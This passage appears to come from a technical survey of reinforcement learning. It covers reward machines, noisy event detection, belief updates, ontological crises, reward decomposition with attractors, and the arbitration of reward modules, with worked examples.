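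The resulting machines made some hard tasks learnable. On three long tasks with keys, doors and obstacles in the grid world MiniGrid, agents with the generated machines earned nearly the maximum reward, while none of the other methods made progress. In Craftium, a Minecraft-like 3D world, a standard agent with a machine learned to gather wood, stone and iron and then mine a diamond, but it made almost no progress without the machine. On simulated robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, the machines raised success rates in most cases. All these results are averages over only three runs. The agents without machines also received only a single reward, at the end of the task, so the experiments mainly show that GPT-4o chose useful intermediate steps.

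The written instructions help agents transfer what they learn between tasks. The agent's policy receives a numerical representation of the current instruction, so it can use what it learns about picking up a blue key in one task when it does another. In a test on up to ten tasks at once, agents needed both the machine's rewards and these representations to keep performing well. One agent solved a new task made up of familiar steps without further training.

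Creus Castanyer and colleagues list where people had to correct the machines:

| Task | Correction |
|---|---|
| MiniGrid: DoorKey, BlockedUnlockPickup | None |
| MiniGrid: UnlockPickup | Handle the case where the agent drops the key |
| MiniGrid: KeyCorridor | Add intermediate rewards, for example for entering new rooms |
| Craftium | None |
| Meta-World | Rescale the rewards, because robots learned to grasp the object and then not move it |

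The Meta-World problem appeared only after training, so reading the machine was not enough to catch it. For another 1,000 grid tasks, the researchers had several open models write machines and asked another language model to judge whether the machines were correct. The judge rated larger models' machines correct more often, but a judge that only reads a machine would probably miss a problem like the one in Meta-World.

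Simple automatic checks would help too. The Craftium machine printed in the paper has a transition to a fifth state that is missing from its list of states. It also assigns the rewards for stone, iron and diamond to transitions that don't exist. Taken literally, it would give a reward of 0.25 for wood and nothing afterwards. The agent learned the whole sequence, so the training code presumably interpreted the rewards differently. A program could find both errors by comparing the lists of states, transitions and rewards.

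A more basic limitation is that the generated labelling functions read the simulator's internal records. The function for "the door is open" scans every cell of the grid, including cells the agent can't see. A physical robot has no such records and must detect events with sensors.

### When event detectors make mistakes

Suppose the robot's coffee detector has a false alarm rate of 1% per step. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 steps is

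$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

So in about 63% of such episodes, the machine wrongly moves to $u_1$, and the robot sets off to deliver coffee it doesn't have. Missed detections are much less of a problem, because a 1% chance of missing the coffee matters only on the few steps when the robot is at a coffee machine, while a false alarm can happen on any step. To keep the chance of a false alarm to 1% over the whole episode, the false-alarm rate per step would have to be about 0.01%.

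Real errors are often not independent. If a poster of a coffee cup triggers the detector every time the robot passes, the chance of a false alarm depends on the route, and the 63% figure no longer applies. Taking more readings in front of the poster doesn't help, because they repeat the same error.

### Keeping a belief over machine states

The agent can keep a probability for each machine state instead of trusting each detection. It first works out how likely the event is, given the detector's output. Parac and colleagues do this for an office with two coffee cells among 108 and a detector that is right 99% of the time, both at coffee cells and elsewhere. Over 10,800 steps spread evenly across the map, the robot would be on a coffee cell 200 times, giving 198 correct detections. The other 10,600 steps would give 106 false alarms. The probability that a coffee detection is correct is therefore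 198/304, or about 0.65.

The second step updates the belief $b$ over machine states:

$$b_{t+1}(u') = \sum_{u}\sum_{\sigma} b_t(u)\, P(\sigma)\, \mathbf{1}\bigl[\delta_u(u,\sigma) = u'\bigr]$$

Here $P(\sigma)$ is the probability that exactly the events in $\sigma$ happened, and the last factor is 1 if those events move the machine from $u$ to $u'$ and 0 otherwise. If the agent was almost certainly in $u_0$, one coffee detection raises its belief in $u_1$ to about 0.65.

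A policy that takes this belief as an input can weigh the risk of being wrong. Suppose the agent is at (4,6), two steps from the office and one from the coffee machine, with $\gamma = 0.9$. Getting coffee first guarantees a delivery in four steps, worth 0.73. Going straight to the office is worth 0.9 if the agent has coffee. If it doesn't, it has to go back for coffee and delivers after eight steps in total, which is worth 0.48. With a belief of 0.65, going straight to the office is worth 0.75 on average, slightly more than getting coffee first. With a belief of 0.5, it is worth 0.69, so the agent should get coffee first.

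In *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared several ways of handling uncertain labels. The simplest, thresholding, treats any event with a probability above 0.5 as having happened, so it would turn the 0.65 into certainty. They also tested the belief update above and found that it can count the same evidence more than once. If the agent stays on the same cell and the detector keeps giving the same output for the same reason, the agent learns nothing new. But the update treats each reading as another chance that the event happened, so the belief rises from 0.65 to 0.88 and then 0.96. A recurrent neural network can learn to avoid this, but Li and colleagues' version needs perfect labels during training.

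### Learning a machine from noisy labels

Noise is a bigger problem when the agent also has to learn the machine. A single false alarm can look like a counterexample, and a method that must explain every episode will add states to account for sensor errors. Parać and colleagues' method, Prob-IRM, can leave some episodes unexplained. The earlier version in *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) worked only in grid worlds, while the October 2026 version also handles continuous environments.

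Prob-IRM turns each uncertain record into ten definite ones by drawing events at random according to their probabilities. If coffee has a probability of 0.9 at some step, about nine of the ten versions include it. A logic-learning program, ILASP, then looks for the machine with the lowest total cost:

$$\text{cost} = \text{length of the machine's rules} + \text{penalties for unexplained examples}$$

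The penalty for leaving a version unexplained is larger if that version appears often, so the program prioritizes frequent versions over rare errors. Successful episodes are scarce early in training, so Prob-IRM gives them extra weight. It also adds examples generated from the previous machine, because the evidence for other parts of the task would otherwise disappear once the agent settles on one route.

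The agent always knows whether an episode ended in success or failure or was still unfinished. Prob-IRM compares this outcome with the agent's final belief over machine states and learns a new reward machine when the average mismatch gets too large. Meanwhile, the agent trains on its position and this belief, with shaping rewards for apparent progress.

The main experiments made the detector for the first required event noisy. Parac and colleagues describe noise levels by "sensor confidence", the probability that a detected event really happened, and tested 100%, 90% and 80%. The sensors were more accurate than these percentages suggest. With two coffee cells among 108, a confidence of 80% corresponds to a false alarm rate of only about 0.5% per step. The 1% detector in the example above is noisier, with a confidence of 65%.

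On the coffee and combined coffee and mail tasks, Prob-IRM did about as well as an agent with a correct handwritten machine, though it took longer to learn. It learned to visit A, B, C and D in order at 100% and 90% confidence, but did worse at 80%. An older method that assumes perfect labels did well without noise but much worse with it. Prob-IRM solved all three water world tasks at every noise level.

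An agent with a recurrent network instead of a reward machine failed all three office tasks, even without noise. This is weak evidence against learned memory, which has done well elsewhere. The network had only 32 memory units, the largest size the researchers tried, and the agent didn't receive the shaping rewards.

When all three detectors in the coffee task were noisy, the learned machine outperformed the handwritten one. With the handwritten machine, small probabilities of false coffee and office events added up until the agent believed it had finished, which ended the episode early. With the learned machine, this belief grew more slowly. A machine that describes the task correctly is therefore not always the best one to use with noisy detectors.

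In another test, the researchers replaced the artificial noise with trained classifiers, which made several kinds of error. Neither reward machine led to optimal behaviour, but the learned one performed only slightly worse than the handwritten one.

At 80% confidence, Prob-IRM performed well on sequences of up to three locations, less well on four, and far worse on five. The method needs enough error-free records to learn the right order, and each extra location makes such records less likely. Learning the reward machine took under 1% of the running time on the coffee tasks, but an average of 27% on the four-location task at 80% confidence, and 75% in the worst case.

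Prob-IRM is also not guaranteed to converge, because it tolerates unexplained episodes. Suppose a task accepts either A or B, and the penalty for adding a second rule is larger than the penalty for ignoring half the examples. Prob-IRM can then switch back and forth between "reach A" and "reach B" as each becomes more common in the data. Parac and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because every switch needs exponentially more episodes than the one before.

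### Reading the state directly

Krug and Neider remove the labelling function altogether. A transition in their symbolic reward machines has a condition on the environment state, called a guard. In a continuous version of the office, the guard for reaching the office could be

$$4 \le x < 5 \;\wedge\; 4 \le y < 5$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the agent's coordinates. The method works with any environment that provides states and rewards, and it updates all machine states after each step, as QRM does. It converges under the same conditions as Q-learning. A second algorithm learns the machine from counterexamples, either by choosing from a list of possible guards or by filling in the numbers in a template such as the one above. In Krug and Neider's experiments, the new machines matched the results of existing reward machine methods.

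But the guards in a symbolic reward machine put details of the map, such as the office's location, into the goal. If the office moves, an ordinary reward machine stays the same and only the labelling function changes, whereas every symbolic machine for a task involving the office needs new guards. Guards also need variables with a clear meaning. Coordinates work well, but it is hard to write "holding coffee" as a condition on the pixels of a camera image. An object-based world model could supply more suitable variables.

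### When a new world model replaces the old one

The link between goal and world, whether it is in a labelling function or a guard, refers to the states of a particular model. Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) studies what happens when an agent replaces that model. He uses "ontology" to mean the set of states and entities an agent uses to describe the world. If the agent's goal assigns values to the states of its old model, those values are undefined in the new one.

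De Blanc proposes translating the states. For two models with finitely many states and the same actions, he looks for a mapping $\phi$ that gives each new state $s_1$ a probability distribution over the old states $s_0$. The value of a new state is then the average value of the old states it corresponds to:

$$U_{\text{new}}(s_1) = \sum_{s_0} \phi(s_0 \mid s_1)\, U_{\text{old}}(s_0)$$

The mapping $\phi$ from new states to old ones is chosen by comparing how the two models behave, and it is paired with a second mapping from old states to new ones. Translating a state into the other model, taking an action there and translating the outcome back should give nearly the same result as taking the action in the original model.

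The translation is easy if the new model only adds detail. Suppose it also records whether the office lights are on, which affects nothing else. Each old state then corresponds to two new ones, the dynamics match exactly, and both new states take the old state's value.

Matching an old model's states to a new model's by their behaviour doesn't always identify what the goal was about. For example, a machine might dispense coffee or tea at random, in cups that look the same to the robot. The old model has states called "coffee" and "tea", and the new one has states called X and Y with identical dynamics. X matches "coffee" and "tea" equally well, but if the goal is to deliver coffee, the wrong match will make the robot deliver tea. Someone would have to supply more information, such as an example of a cup known to contain coffee.

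The method also produces an answer when there may be no right one. If the new model distinguishes full, half-full and empty cups, $\phi$ might treat a half-full cup as "coffee" with probability 0.5, which would make delivering it worth half as much as delivering a full one. The person who ordered the coffee might consider half a cup fine or worthless, and the dynamics of cups don't show which. A close match in behaviour also doesn't show that the values are right, because the states that matter most to the goal may be a tiny part of the model. Finally, the agent needs complete descriptions of both models and must search over all possible mappings, which is feasible for small grids but not for large learned models.

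The same mapping could translate event labels for a reward machine. If $\phi$ gives a new state a probability of 0.8 of being the old "office" cell, the office event has a probability of 0.8 there, and the agent could use that probability to update its belief over machine states. But like the error caused by the poster of the coffee cup, errors in the mapping would recur on every visit to the same state, and the agent would wrongly count each recurrence as new evidence.

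## Rewards that are sums of parts

Whereas a reward machine splits a task into successive stages, reward decomposition splits it into goals that apply at the same time, such as delivering coffee, delivering mail and not breaking decorations. The designer writes

$$r(s,a,s') = \sum_{k=1}^{n} r_k(s,a,s')$$

and gives each component $r_k$ its own module, which learns Q-values $Q_k$ for that component alone. An aggregator adds up the modules' values for each action and selects the action with the largest total.

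The main attraction is that each module can ignore most of the state. *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning* (Simpkins and Isbell, 2019) gives the example of a rabbit that looks for food on a 5 × 5 grid while avoiding a wolf. The rabbit, the food and the wolf can each be in any of 25 cells, so the full problem has 25³ = 15,625 states. A food module needs only the positions of the rabbit and the food, and a wolf module only those of the rabbit and the wolf, so each module has 25² = 625 states.

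Every reward function has infinitely many decompositions, and many of them are useless. If the designer gave each module half of the rabbit's reward, both modules would still need all 15,625 states.

### When the modules' values add up

If every module evaluates the same policy $\pi$ with the same discount factor, the modules' Q-values add up to the Q-value of the whole reward:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Bigl[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \sum_k r_{k,t}\Bigr] = \sum_k \mathbb{E}_\pi\Bigl[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_{k,t}\Bigr] = \sum_k Q_k^\pi(s,a)$$

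Here $r_{k,t}$ is component $k$ of the reward at step $t$, counting from when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. The proof only reorders the terms, which is allowed because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. The proof holds for any policy, including a random one.

The aggregator's totals are therefore correct if the modules learn the values of the policy the agent follows. Sarsa learns these values if every module applies the usual update with its own reward and the action the aggregator chose next.

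In *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Russell and Zimdars (2003) showed that training the modules with Sarsa leads to a globally optimal policy, while training them with Q-learning does not. Sarsa estimates values for the agent's actual behaviour, which is an advantage here because the mail module should predict how much mail the agent will deliver given everything else it has to do.

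*Multiple-Goal Reinforcement Learning with Modular Sarsa(0)* (Sprague and Ballard, 2003) proposed GM-Sarsa, which Simpkins and Isbell describe as equivalent to Q-decomposition. Earlier methods found the best policy for each goal separately and then merged the policies. Sprague and Ballard objected that such policies might not work well together.

### Why separate Q-learning overestimates

With Q-learning, the target for module $k$ is $r_k + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_k(s',a')$. This is the right target if module $k$ will choose every later action. But the agent can take only one action at a time, and the best action for coffee may not be the best one for mail.

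Suppose moving left is worth 0.9 for coffee and 0.6 for mail, while moving right is worth 0.6 for coffee and 0.8 for mail. Adding each module's maximum gives 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7. The better of the two actions, moving left, has a total of only 1.5. In general,

$$\sum_k \max_a Q_k(s,a) \;\ge\; \max_a \sum_k Q_k(s,a)$$

Let $a^*$ be the action with the largest total value across modules. Each module's own maximum is at least its value for $a^*$, so the sum of the maxima is at least the total for $a^*$. The two are equal only if some action is best for every module. Separate Q-learning uses the sum of the maxima where the Bellman equation for the whole reward uses the total for $a^*$, so it overvalues states in which the modules favour different actions.

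The overestimate is largest in states where the agent has not yet chosen between its goals, which makes actions that lead to those states look too good compared with the alternatives. A uniform overestimate would not affect the agent's choice, because the aggregator only compares actions.

### Attractors

*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) shows that this error can stop an agent from pursuing any of its goals. In the paper's simplest example, the agent has three actions: stay where it is, achieve goal 1 or achieve goal 2. Achieving either goal ends the episode.

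Suppose both goals are worth 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$. Achieving a goal gives one module a reward of 1 and the other nothing, for a total of 1. If the agent stays, each module's value is 0.9, the discounted reward for reaching its own goal on the next step. These values add up to 1.8, which is more than 1, so the agent stays. The calculation is the same on every later step, so the agent stays forever and earns nothing.

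This resembles Buridan's ass, the donkey in philosophy that starves because it can't choose between food and water, but the agent scores staying above either goal, so random tie-breaking can't help. If goal 1 were worth 1.5 instead of 1, staying would still score higher, at 0.9 × 2.5 = 2.25 against 1.5 for the better goal. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the agent prefers staying unless one goal is worth at least nine times as much as the other.

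Laroche and colleagues call such a state an attractor. The formal condition is

$$\max_a \sum_k Q_k(s,a) \;<\; \gamma \sum_k \max_a Q_k(s,a)$$

where the right side is the modules' total value for doing nothing for one step. An agent can also get stuck while moving. If the action "stay" instead took it to a random member of a group of similar states, it would wander around the group and never achieve either goal.

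The goals in the first example exclude each other, which might explain the problem there. In Laroche and colleagues' second example, the agent could collect all three fruits. It has a wall directly to its south and a fruit worth 1 two cells away in each of the other three directions.

If the agent moves north, one fruit is now a single move away, which makes it worth $\gamma$ at the time of the decision. The other two are three moves away and worth $\gamma^3$ each. If the agent bumps into the wall, all three fruits remain two moves away and are worth $\gamma^2$ each. The totals are

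$$\text{move: } \gamma + 2\gamma^3 \qquad \text{bump: } 3\gamma^2$$

and the difference is

$$3\gamma^2 - (\gamma + 2\gamma^3) = \gamma(1-\gamma)(2\gamma - 1)$$

This is positive whenever $\gamma$ is between 0.5 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, bumping into the wall scores 2.43 and moving scores 2.36, so the agent bumps into the wall indefinitely. Both scores are too high, because each fruit after the first takes four more moves, which makes the best route worth only $\gamma + \gamma^5 + \gamma^9 = 1.88$. With $\gamma = 0.4$, moving scores higher, at 0.53 to 0.48.

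### Conditions that rule attractors out

Laroche and colleagues prove two sufficient conditions. The first is that every module is progressive, meaning that no action is worse for it than losing one turn:

$$Q_k(s,a) \ge \gamma \max_{a'} Q_k(s,a') \quad \text{for every state and action}$$

The sum of these inequalities over the modules contradicts the definition of an attractor. Some scheduling problems meet this condition, because working on one job delays the others but never undoes them. Navigation doesn't meet it, because a step towards one fruit can be a step away from another. Tasks in which achieving one goal ends the episode before the agent has achieved the rest don't meet it either.

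Navigation tasks can meet the second condition instead. If moves are deterministic, the agent can undo any move with another, and no reward is negative, there are no attractors when

$$\gamma \le \frac{1}{m-1}$$

where $m$ is the number of actions. With four directions, the limit is 1/3. A fourth fruit in the example, two cells to the south, shows where this number comes from. Moving then scores $\gamma + 3\gamma^3$ and waiting would score $4\gamma^2$, and waiting is better whenever $\gamma$ is between 1/3 and 1. But with a fruit on every side there is no wall to bump into, so the agent has to move anyway. Laroche and colleagues therefore relax the limit to 1/2 for agents that can stay in place only by using up one of their four moves on a wall.

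The office fails this test for two reasons: breaking a decoration gives a negative reward, and the agent can't undo the breakage. Such a low discount factor also changes the task. At $\gamma = 1/3$, a reward ten moves away is worth about 0.00005, so the agent practically ignores everything that isn't close. Even an agent that never gets stuck may take a poor route.

### Three assumptions about later actions

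The inequality comes from what each module assumes about the agent's later actions. Laroche and colleagues compare three possible assumptions:

| Planning | Target for module $k$ | Policy the module evaluates |
|---|---|---|
| Egocentric | $r_k + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_k(s',a')$ | The best policy for that module alone |
| Agnostic | $r_k + \frac{\gamma}{m} \sum_{a'} Q_k(s',a')$ | Random actions |
| Empathic | $r_k + \gamma\, Q_k(s',a^*)$ | The aggregator's own choices |

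In the last row, $a^*$ is the action with the largest total in $s'$.

Agnostic modules all evaluate the same random policy, so their values add up exactly and there are no attractors. But each total is the value of acting at random from the next step onwards. On a bridge one cell wide, two of the four moves lead to a fall, so the chance of surviving three random moves is 1/8. An agnostic agent therefore avoids the bridge, even though it could walk straight across.

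Empathic planning corrects both faults if every module sees the full state. Adding up the modules' targets gives

$$\sum_k \bigl[ r_k + \gamma\, Q_k(s',a^*) \bigr] = r + \gamma \max_{a'} \sum_k Q_k(s',a')$$

which is the ordinary Q-learning target for the whole reward. The totals therefore converge to the optimal Q-values.

The same equation shows that the split saves nothing in this case. If the modules store their values in tables over the full state and share a learning rate, the sum of their values changes after every step exactly as a single Q-table would. With tables, the split saves something only if each module ignores part of the state, which also removes the guarantee.

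A module for one fruit may see only the agent's position. From the same junction, the aggregator may go east in one game because most of the remaining fruits are there, and west in the next because a ghost blocks the way. The module can't distinguish the two games, so it can only estimate which action the aggregator will choose. The modules' targets then no longer refer to one shared action, and their sum is no longer the maximum in the Bellman equation. The estimate also changes as the modules learn, because the aggregator's choices depend on their values. Laroche and colleagues can't guarantee that learning converges, although it did in all their experiments.

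Egocentric and agnostic modules converge with a partial view of the state if the part each one sees is itself Markovian. Neither kind needs to predict the aggregator, so a designer can add or remove a goal without changing the other modules' values, which makes them modules in the full sense. An empathic module's values depend on all the other goals. *Strategy Masking* (2025) describes agents whose users can leave selected components out of the sum at decision time. If the components are all values of one shared policy, the remaining ones still reflect a policy that pursues the goal the user removed.

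### The Pac-Boy experiments

Laroche and colleagues tested all three kinds of planning in Pac-Boy, a simplified Pac-Man. The maze has 76 positions, and at the start of a game, each one except Pac-Boy's has a 50% chance of containing a fruit. Eating a fruit gives a reward of 1, and touching either of two randomly moving ghosts gives a reward of −10. A game ends when Pac-Boy has eaten all the fruit or after 300 steps.

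The full game has about $10^{28}$ states, mostly because of the possible arrangements of fruit. The modular agents had one module with 76 states for each possible fruit and one with 76² = 5,776 states for each ghost, which is few enough for tables. On average, the best possible score is 37.5, while random play scores about −80.

| Agent | Result |
|---|---|
| Egocentric, $\gamma = 0.4$ | Near-optimal, and finished games about 20 turns sooner than the empathic agent |
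| Egocentric, $\gamma = 0.9$ | Went to the middle of the maze and stopped there |
| Agnostic, $\gamma = 0.9$ | Collected most of the fruit but rarely all of it |
| Empathic, $\gamma = 0.9$ | Near-optimal, though it had some trouble with the last fruits |
| Deep Q-network, undivided | Far from optimal, and sometimes ran into ghosts |

The egocentric agent with $\gamma = 0.9$ avoided ghosts perfectly but moved only when one came close. Its individual modules had learned their tasks well, so the failure came from adding their values. The agent didn't get stuck with $\gamma = 0.4$, which is above the strict limit of 1/3 but below the relaxed limit of 1/2.

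Short-sightedness suits this game because heading for the nearest fruit is close to the best strategy, but it works less well when rewards are noisy. When Laroche and colleagues added random noise to every module's reward, the empathic agent did better than the egocentric one, even when the empathic agent's noise had 100 times the variance. A fruit ten moves away is worth 0.39 at $\gamma = 0.9$ but only about 0.0003 at $\gamma = 0.4$, which even slight noise can hide.

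### Why a worse target can give a better agent

Egocentric and agnostic values are incorrect estimates of the optimal return, but agents that learn them can outperform agents that aim for the correct values. Laroche and colleagues isolated the reason in an experiment without trial and error. They trained neural networks to predict exact values for 1,000 states of a 5 × 5 grid with five fruits, then let an agent move to the neighbouring cell with the highest predicted value.

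To compute the optimal return, a network has to find the best of the 120 orders in which the agent could visit the fruits, whereas the egocentric total depends only on the distance to each fruit. With exact values, the optimal target produced much better routes than the egocentric one. With trained networks, the egocentric target did better because its simpler function was easier to learn. Learning a separate value for each fruit was even faster. The advantage disappeared as $\gamma$ approached 1 and attractors came to dominate the agent's behavior.

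van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, found the same pattern in agents that learn from experience. Their Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA) is a neural network with a separate output, or head, for each component of the reward. They compared it with a deep Q-network (DQN) on a 10 × 10 grid with ten possible fruit locations, five of which contained fruit in each episode. Both agents used the same network. DQN trained only the sum of the heads, while HRA trained each head on its own fruit, and HRA clearly learned better.

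HRA improved further when each head received only the agent's position and whether its own fruit was present. The same change made DQN worse, probably because a sum of heads that each receive information about only one fruit can't represent the best order for visiting all of them. HRA got another large boost when the designers specified which heads had no reward left to collect, which reduced the problem to a table.

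HRA did best here with agnostic values, which are the values of a random policy. A random walk reaches nearby fruit sooner and more often than distant fruit, so these values point towards the nearest fruit. The result surprised van Seijen and colleagues, since one might expect a random policy's values to produce behaviour only slightly better than random.

### Ms. Pac-Man

Van Seijen and colleagues then applied HRA to Ms. Pac-Man, an Atari game on which deep reinforcement learning had done poorly. They tested it from the game's usual starting position and from random points in games that people had played:

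| Player | Usual start | Random start |
|---|---|---|
| HRA | 25,304 | 23,770 |
| Human | 15,693 | 15,375 |
| Best earlier learning agent | 6,673 | 2,251 |
| A3C with object positions | 2,423 | 589 |
| A3C with pixels | 2,168 | 626 |

HRA trained on about 150 million frames, compared with 800 million for A3C. It learned close to 1,800 small value functions, one for reaching each location on each of the game's four maps. Each covers around 1,000 states, while the full game has about $10^{77}$. To value a pellet or a ghost, the agent multiplies the value function for that object's location by a weight. When a ghost moves, the agent switches to the value function for the ghost's new location.

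Van Seijen and colleagues supplied a lot of knowledge by hand. Their software extracted the position of every object from the screen. They chose the weights, such as 10 for a pellet and −1,000 for a ghost, and wrote extra modules to encourage exploration. They also had to change how the aggregator added up the values, because with a plain sum, scores rose to about 10,000 and then fell. As the agent got better at predicting ghosts, their penalties increasingly outweighed the last few pellets. The researchers fixed this by rescaling the total for all the point-scoring modules to between 0 and 1 and changing the ghost weight to −10. Choosing such weights is harder when different people write the modules and use different reward scales.

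The A3C results show that knowing the objects' positions isn't enough to explain HRA's score. They don't separate the effect of splitting the reward from the effects of the weights, the location-based value functions and the exploration modules.

Another version of HRA reached 999,990 points, the highest score the game can display. An extra module memorised action sequences that had completed a level, and gave those actions a very high value when the level came up again. This works because the game is deterministic from its usual start. Van Seijen and colleagues acknowledge that the module doesn't generalise, so the score is weak evidence about how well reward decomposition works.

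Later agents scored far more without anyone dividing the game's points by hand. *Agent57* (2020) lists 63,994 points for Agent57, 62,596 for a version of an earlier agent called R2D2, and 243,401 for MuZero. HRA scored 25,304 from the usual start, which corresponds to the test conditions for these scores. Playing Ms. Pac-Man well therefore doesn't require a hand-made split. Such a split may still save data, since Agent57 ran 256 copies of the game at once, each at about 260 steps per second. At that rate, it would get through HRA's 150 million frames in under an hour.

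Agent57 uses a two-part sum. One network learns values for the game score, and another learns values for a bonus that rewards exploration. Both networks evaluate the policy that is best for the weighted sum of their values, an approach that Laroche and colleagues call empathic planning.

### Learning the decomposition

Splitting a reward by hand requires knowing where it comes from. A learning algorithm that is given only the total has to choose among infinitely many decompositions, most of them useless. For an agent that looks for treasure and avoids a monster, the algorithm could split the reward into two equal halves, or into the whole reward and zero. It could also add a function of the agent's position to one part and subtract it from the other.

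Lin, Yang and colleagues, in *RD2* (2020), exclude these by looking at which parts of the state each component needs. If $s_k$ is the part of the state that component $r_k$ depends on, and $H(s_k)$ is the amount of information in it, they look for the decomposition that solves

$$\min \sum_k H(s_k) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_k r_k = r \;\text{ and no } s_i \text{ being part of another } s_j$$

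Splitting the reward into two equal halves fails the last condition because both halves depend on the same variables. Splitting it into the whole reward and zero also fails, because zero depends on no variables, and the empty set is a subset of every set. The treasure and monster rewards meet the condition. Both depend on the agent's position, but only the treasure reward depends on the treasure's position, and only the monster reward depends on the monster's.

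RD2 trains a neural network with a mask for each component. The mask determines how much of each feature the component can use. Training penalises errors in the total reward, large masks, and masks that overlap too much. The designer still chooses the number of components.

In a small grid world, treasure gave a reward of 2 and hitting the monster gave −2. The total reward was therefore 0 both when the two happened on the same step and when neither did. RD2 distinguished these cases without being given the separate rewards. It predicted 1.92 for the treasure and −1.84 for the monster when both happened, and 0.11 and −0.15 when neither did.

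The splits were less exact in Atari games. In Up'n Down, where jumping on a car earned 2 and reaching a flag earned 3, the correct component accounted for 84% to 99% of the reward in four examples. In Gopher, where filling a hole earned 0.15 and catching a gopher earned 0.8, the component for holes also predicted about a quarter of the reward for catching a gopher.

Lin and colleagues trained agents on the learned components. Every module's target used the action with the largest total Q-value across modules, so the optimal Q-values stayed the same. The agents started more slowly than Rainbow, which does not split the reward, because the early splits were poor, but they later overtook it. They also learned faster than agents using DRDRL, an earlier method that can split only the rewards its own policy encounters. These results are averages over three runs on games that Lin and colleagues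 chose for their multiple sources of reward.

The advantage over undivided agents is less clear in a later comparison. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions*, divided the rewards of six Atari games by hand, for example into points for ghosts and points for pellets in Ms. Pac-Man. Their agent learns how the returns from these sources vary together, and uses the same action in every module's target. It matched or beat HRA on all six games, but on several it did no better than MMDQN, which learns the distribution of the total return without splitting it.

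## Weighing reward modules against each other

An aggregator that adds up values treats a unit of value in one module as equal to a unit in any other. In the earlier example with coffee and mail, moving left had a total value of 1.5 and moving right 1.4, so the agent moved left. If the mail module's programmer had scored each delivery as 10 instead of 1, mail's values of 0.6 and 0.8 would become 6 and 8. The totals would then be 6.9 and 8.6, and the agent would move right, even though each module would still rank the two actions in the same order.

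A designer who writes all the modules can choose matching scales, but a module reused unchanged from another project may have a different scale.

### Five conditions that can't all hold

In 2006, Bhat, Isbell and Mateas showed that no rule for combining modules solves this problem without creating another. They applied Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting, with modules as the voters and actions as the candidates. Simpkins and Isbell list five conditions that a good rule should meet:

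| Condition | What it means for the agent | A rule that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Universality | The rule works for any set of modules | Majority vote on each pair of actions |
| Unanimity | If every module prefers an action, the agent takes it | Always move left |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The choice between two actions doesn't depend on the modules' values for a third | Rescale each module's values to run from 0 to 1, then add |
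| Scale invariance | Rescaling one module's values doesn't change the choice | Add the values as they are |
| No dictator | No module always gets its way | Always follow the coffee module |

No rule meets all five conditions when there are three or more actions. A majority vote meets them with two actions, except when there is a tie, but a third action makes cycles possible. Suppose a coffee module ranks the actions left, right, up; a mail module ranks them right, up, left; and a battery module ranks them up, left, right. Left beats right by two votes to one, right beats up, and up beats left, so the vote produces no winner.

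Rescaling, the most obvious fix, fails the third condition. Suppose left, right and up are worth 10, 6 and 0 for coffee, and 2, 4 and 2 for mail. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the values are 1, 0.6 and 0 for coffee and 0, 1 and 0 for mail, so right beats left by 1.6 to 1. Now suppose the value of up for mail drops to −16. Mail's rescaled values become 0.9, 1 and 0, and left beats right by 1.9 to 1.6. Changing the value of up has reversed the choice between left and right, even though the agent wouldn't choose up in either case.

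Scale invariance has to cover added constants as well as changes of unit. If all values are positive, an arbitrator could multiply the modules' values for each action, and the units would cancel out when it compared the products. Suppose moving left has a value of 4 in the coffee module and 1 in the mail module, and moving right has values of 1 and 3. The products are 4 and 3, so the agent moves left. But if the coffee module's author adds a bonus of 0.3 to every step of an endless task, then with $\gamma = 0.9$ all of that module's values rise by 3. The products become 7 and 12, and the agent moves right, even though it gets the bonus whatever it does.

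Each practical remedy drops one of the conditions. Choosing comparable scales for the modules' rewards drops scale invariance. This does no harm if those rewards are parts of one overall reward, as in Q-decomposition, because the overall reward already fixes their relative scale. Bhat, Isbell and Mateas proposed scheduling instead, in which the designer specifies how the modules share control. The module in charge is then a dictator, but only during its turn. A learned arbitrator also drops the last condition, because in Simpkins and Isbell's account it is itself a special module whose choice always prevails.

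### An arbitrator that learns which module to follow

Simpkins and Isbell's arbitrator, Arbi-Q, is a reinforcement learning agent whose action at each step is to choose a module. The agent then takes the action with the highest Q-value in that module, apart from occasional exploration. The designer writes a separate reward for the arbitrator, which uses Sarsa to learn which module to follow in each state. Arbi-Q doesn't use the sizes of the modules' Q-values. Multiplying them all by ten leaves each module's best action the same, so it can't affect the arbitrator.

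The test used the rabbit that looks for food and avoids a wolf. The food module received 1 for finding food and −0.1 for every other step, and the wolf module received −1 for meeting the wolf and 0.1 for every other step. The researchers scored the agents separately from these rewards, giving 1 for a step that found food, 0.5 for an uneventful step and 0 for meeting the wolf. When they multiplied the wolf module's rewards by ten, the agent that added up values settled at a clearly lower score. Arbi-Q's score didn't change, and was similar to the additive agent's score when the two modules' rewards were on the same scale. The comparison favours Arbi-Q somewhat, because its arbitrator received the score itself as a reward and the additive agent never did.

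However, the designer has to write this overall reward, and so still has to decide how much danger a meal is worth, though in one place instead of across all the modules. Arbi-Q also saves less memory than ordinary modules. If the arbitrator needs the whole state as input, its table has 15,625 × 2 = 31,250 entries, half as many as the table of an undivided agent with four actions. Because the action always comes from a single module, the agent also can't take a compromise that is second best for both modules.

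Gupta, Anand and colleagues (2021) found in *Action Selection For Composable Modular Deep Reinforcement Learning* that this last limitation matters. In their version of the rabbit's world, the predator follows the rabbit almost all the time. Following the food module in any state can get the rabbit killed, and following the predator module leaves it hungry. Arbi-Q was unaffected by scale, as intended, but it learned slowly and ended up with poor policies in this world, a racing task and the Atari game Qbert.

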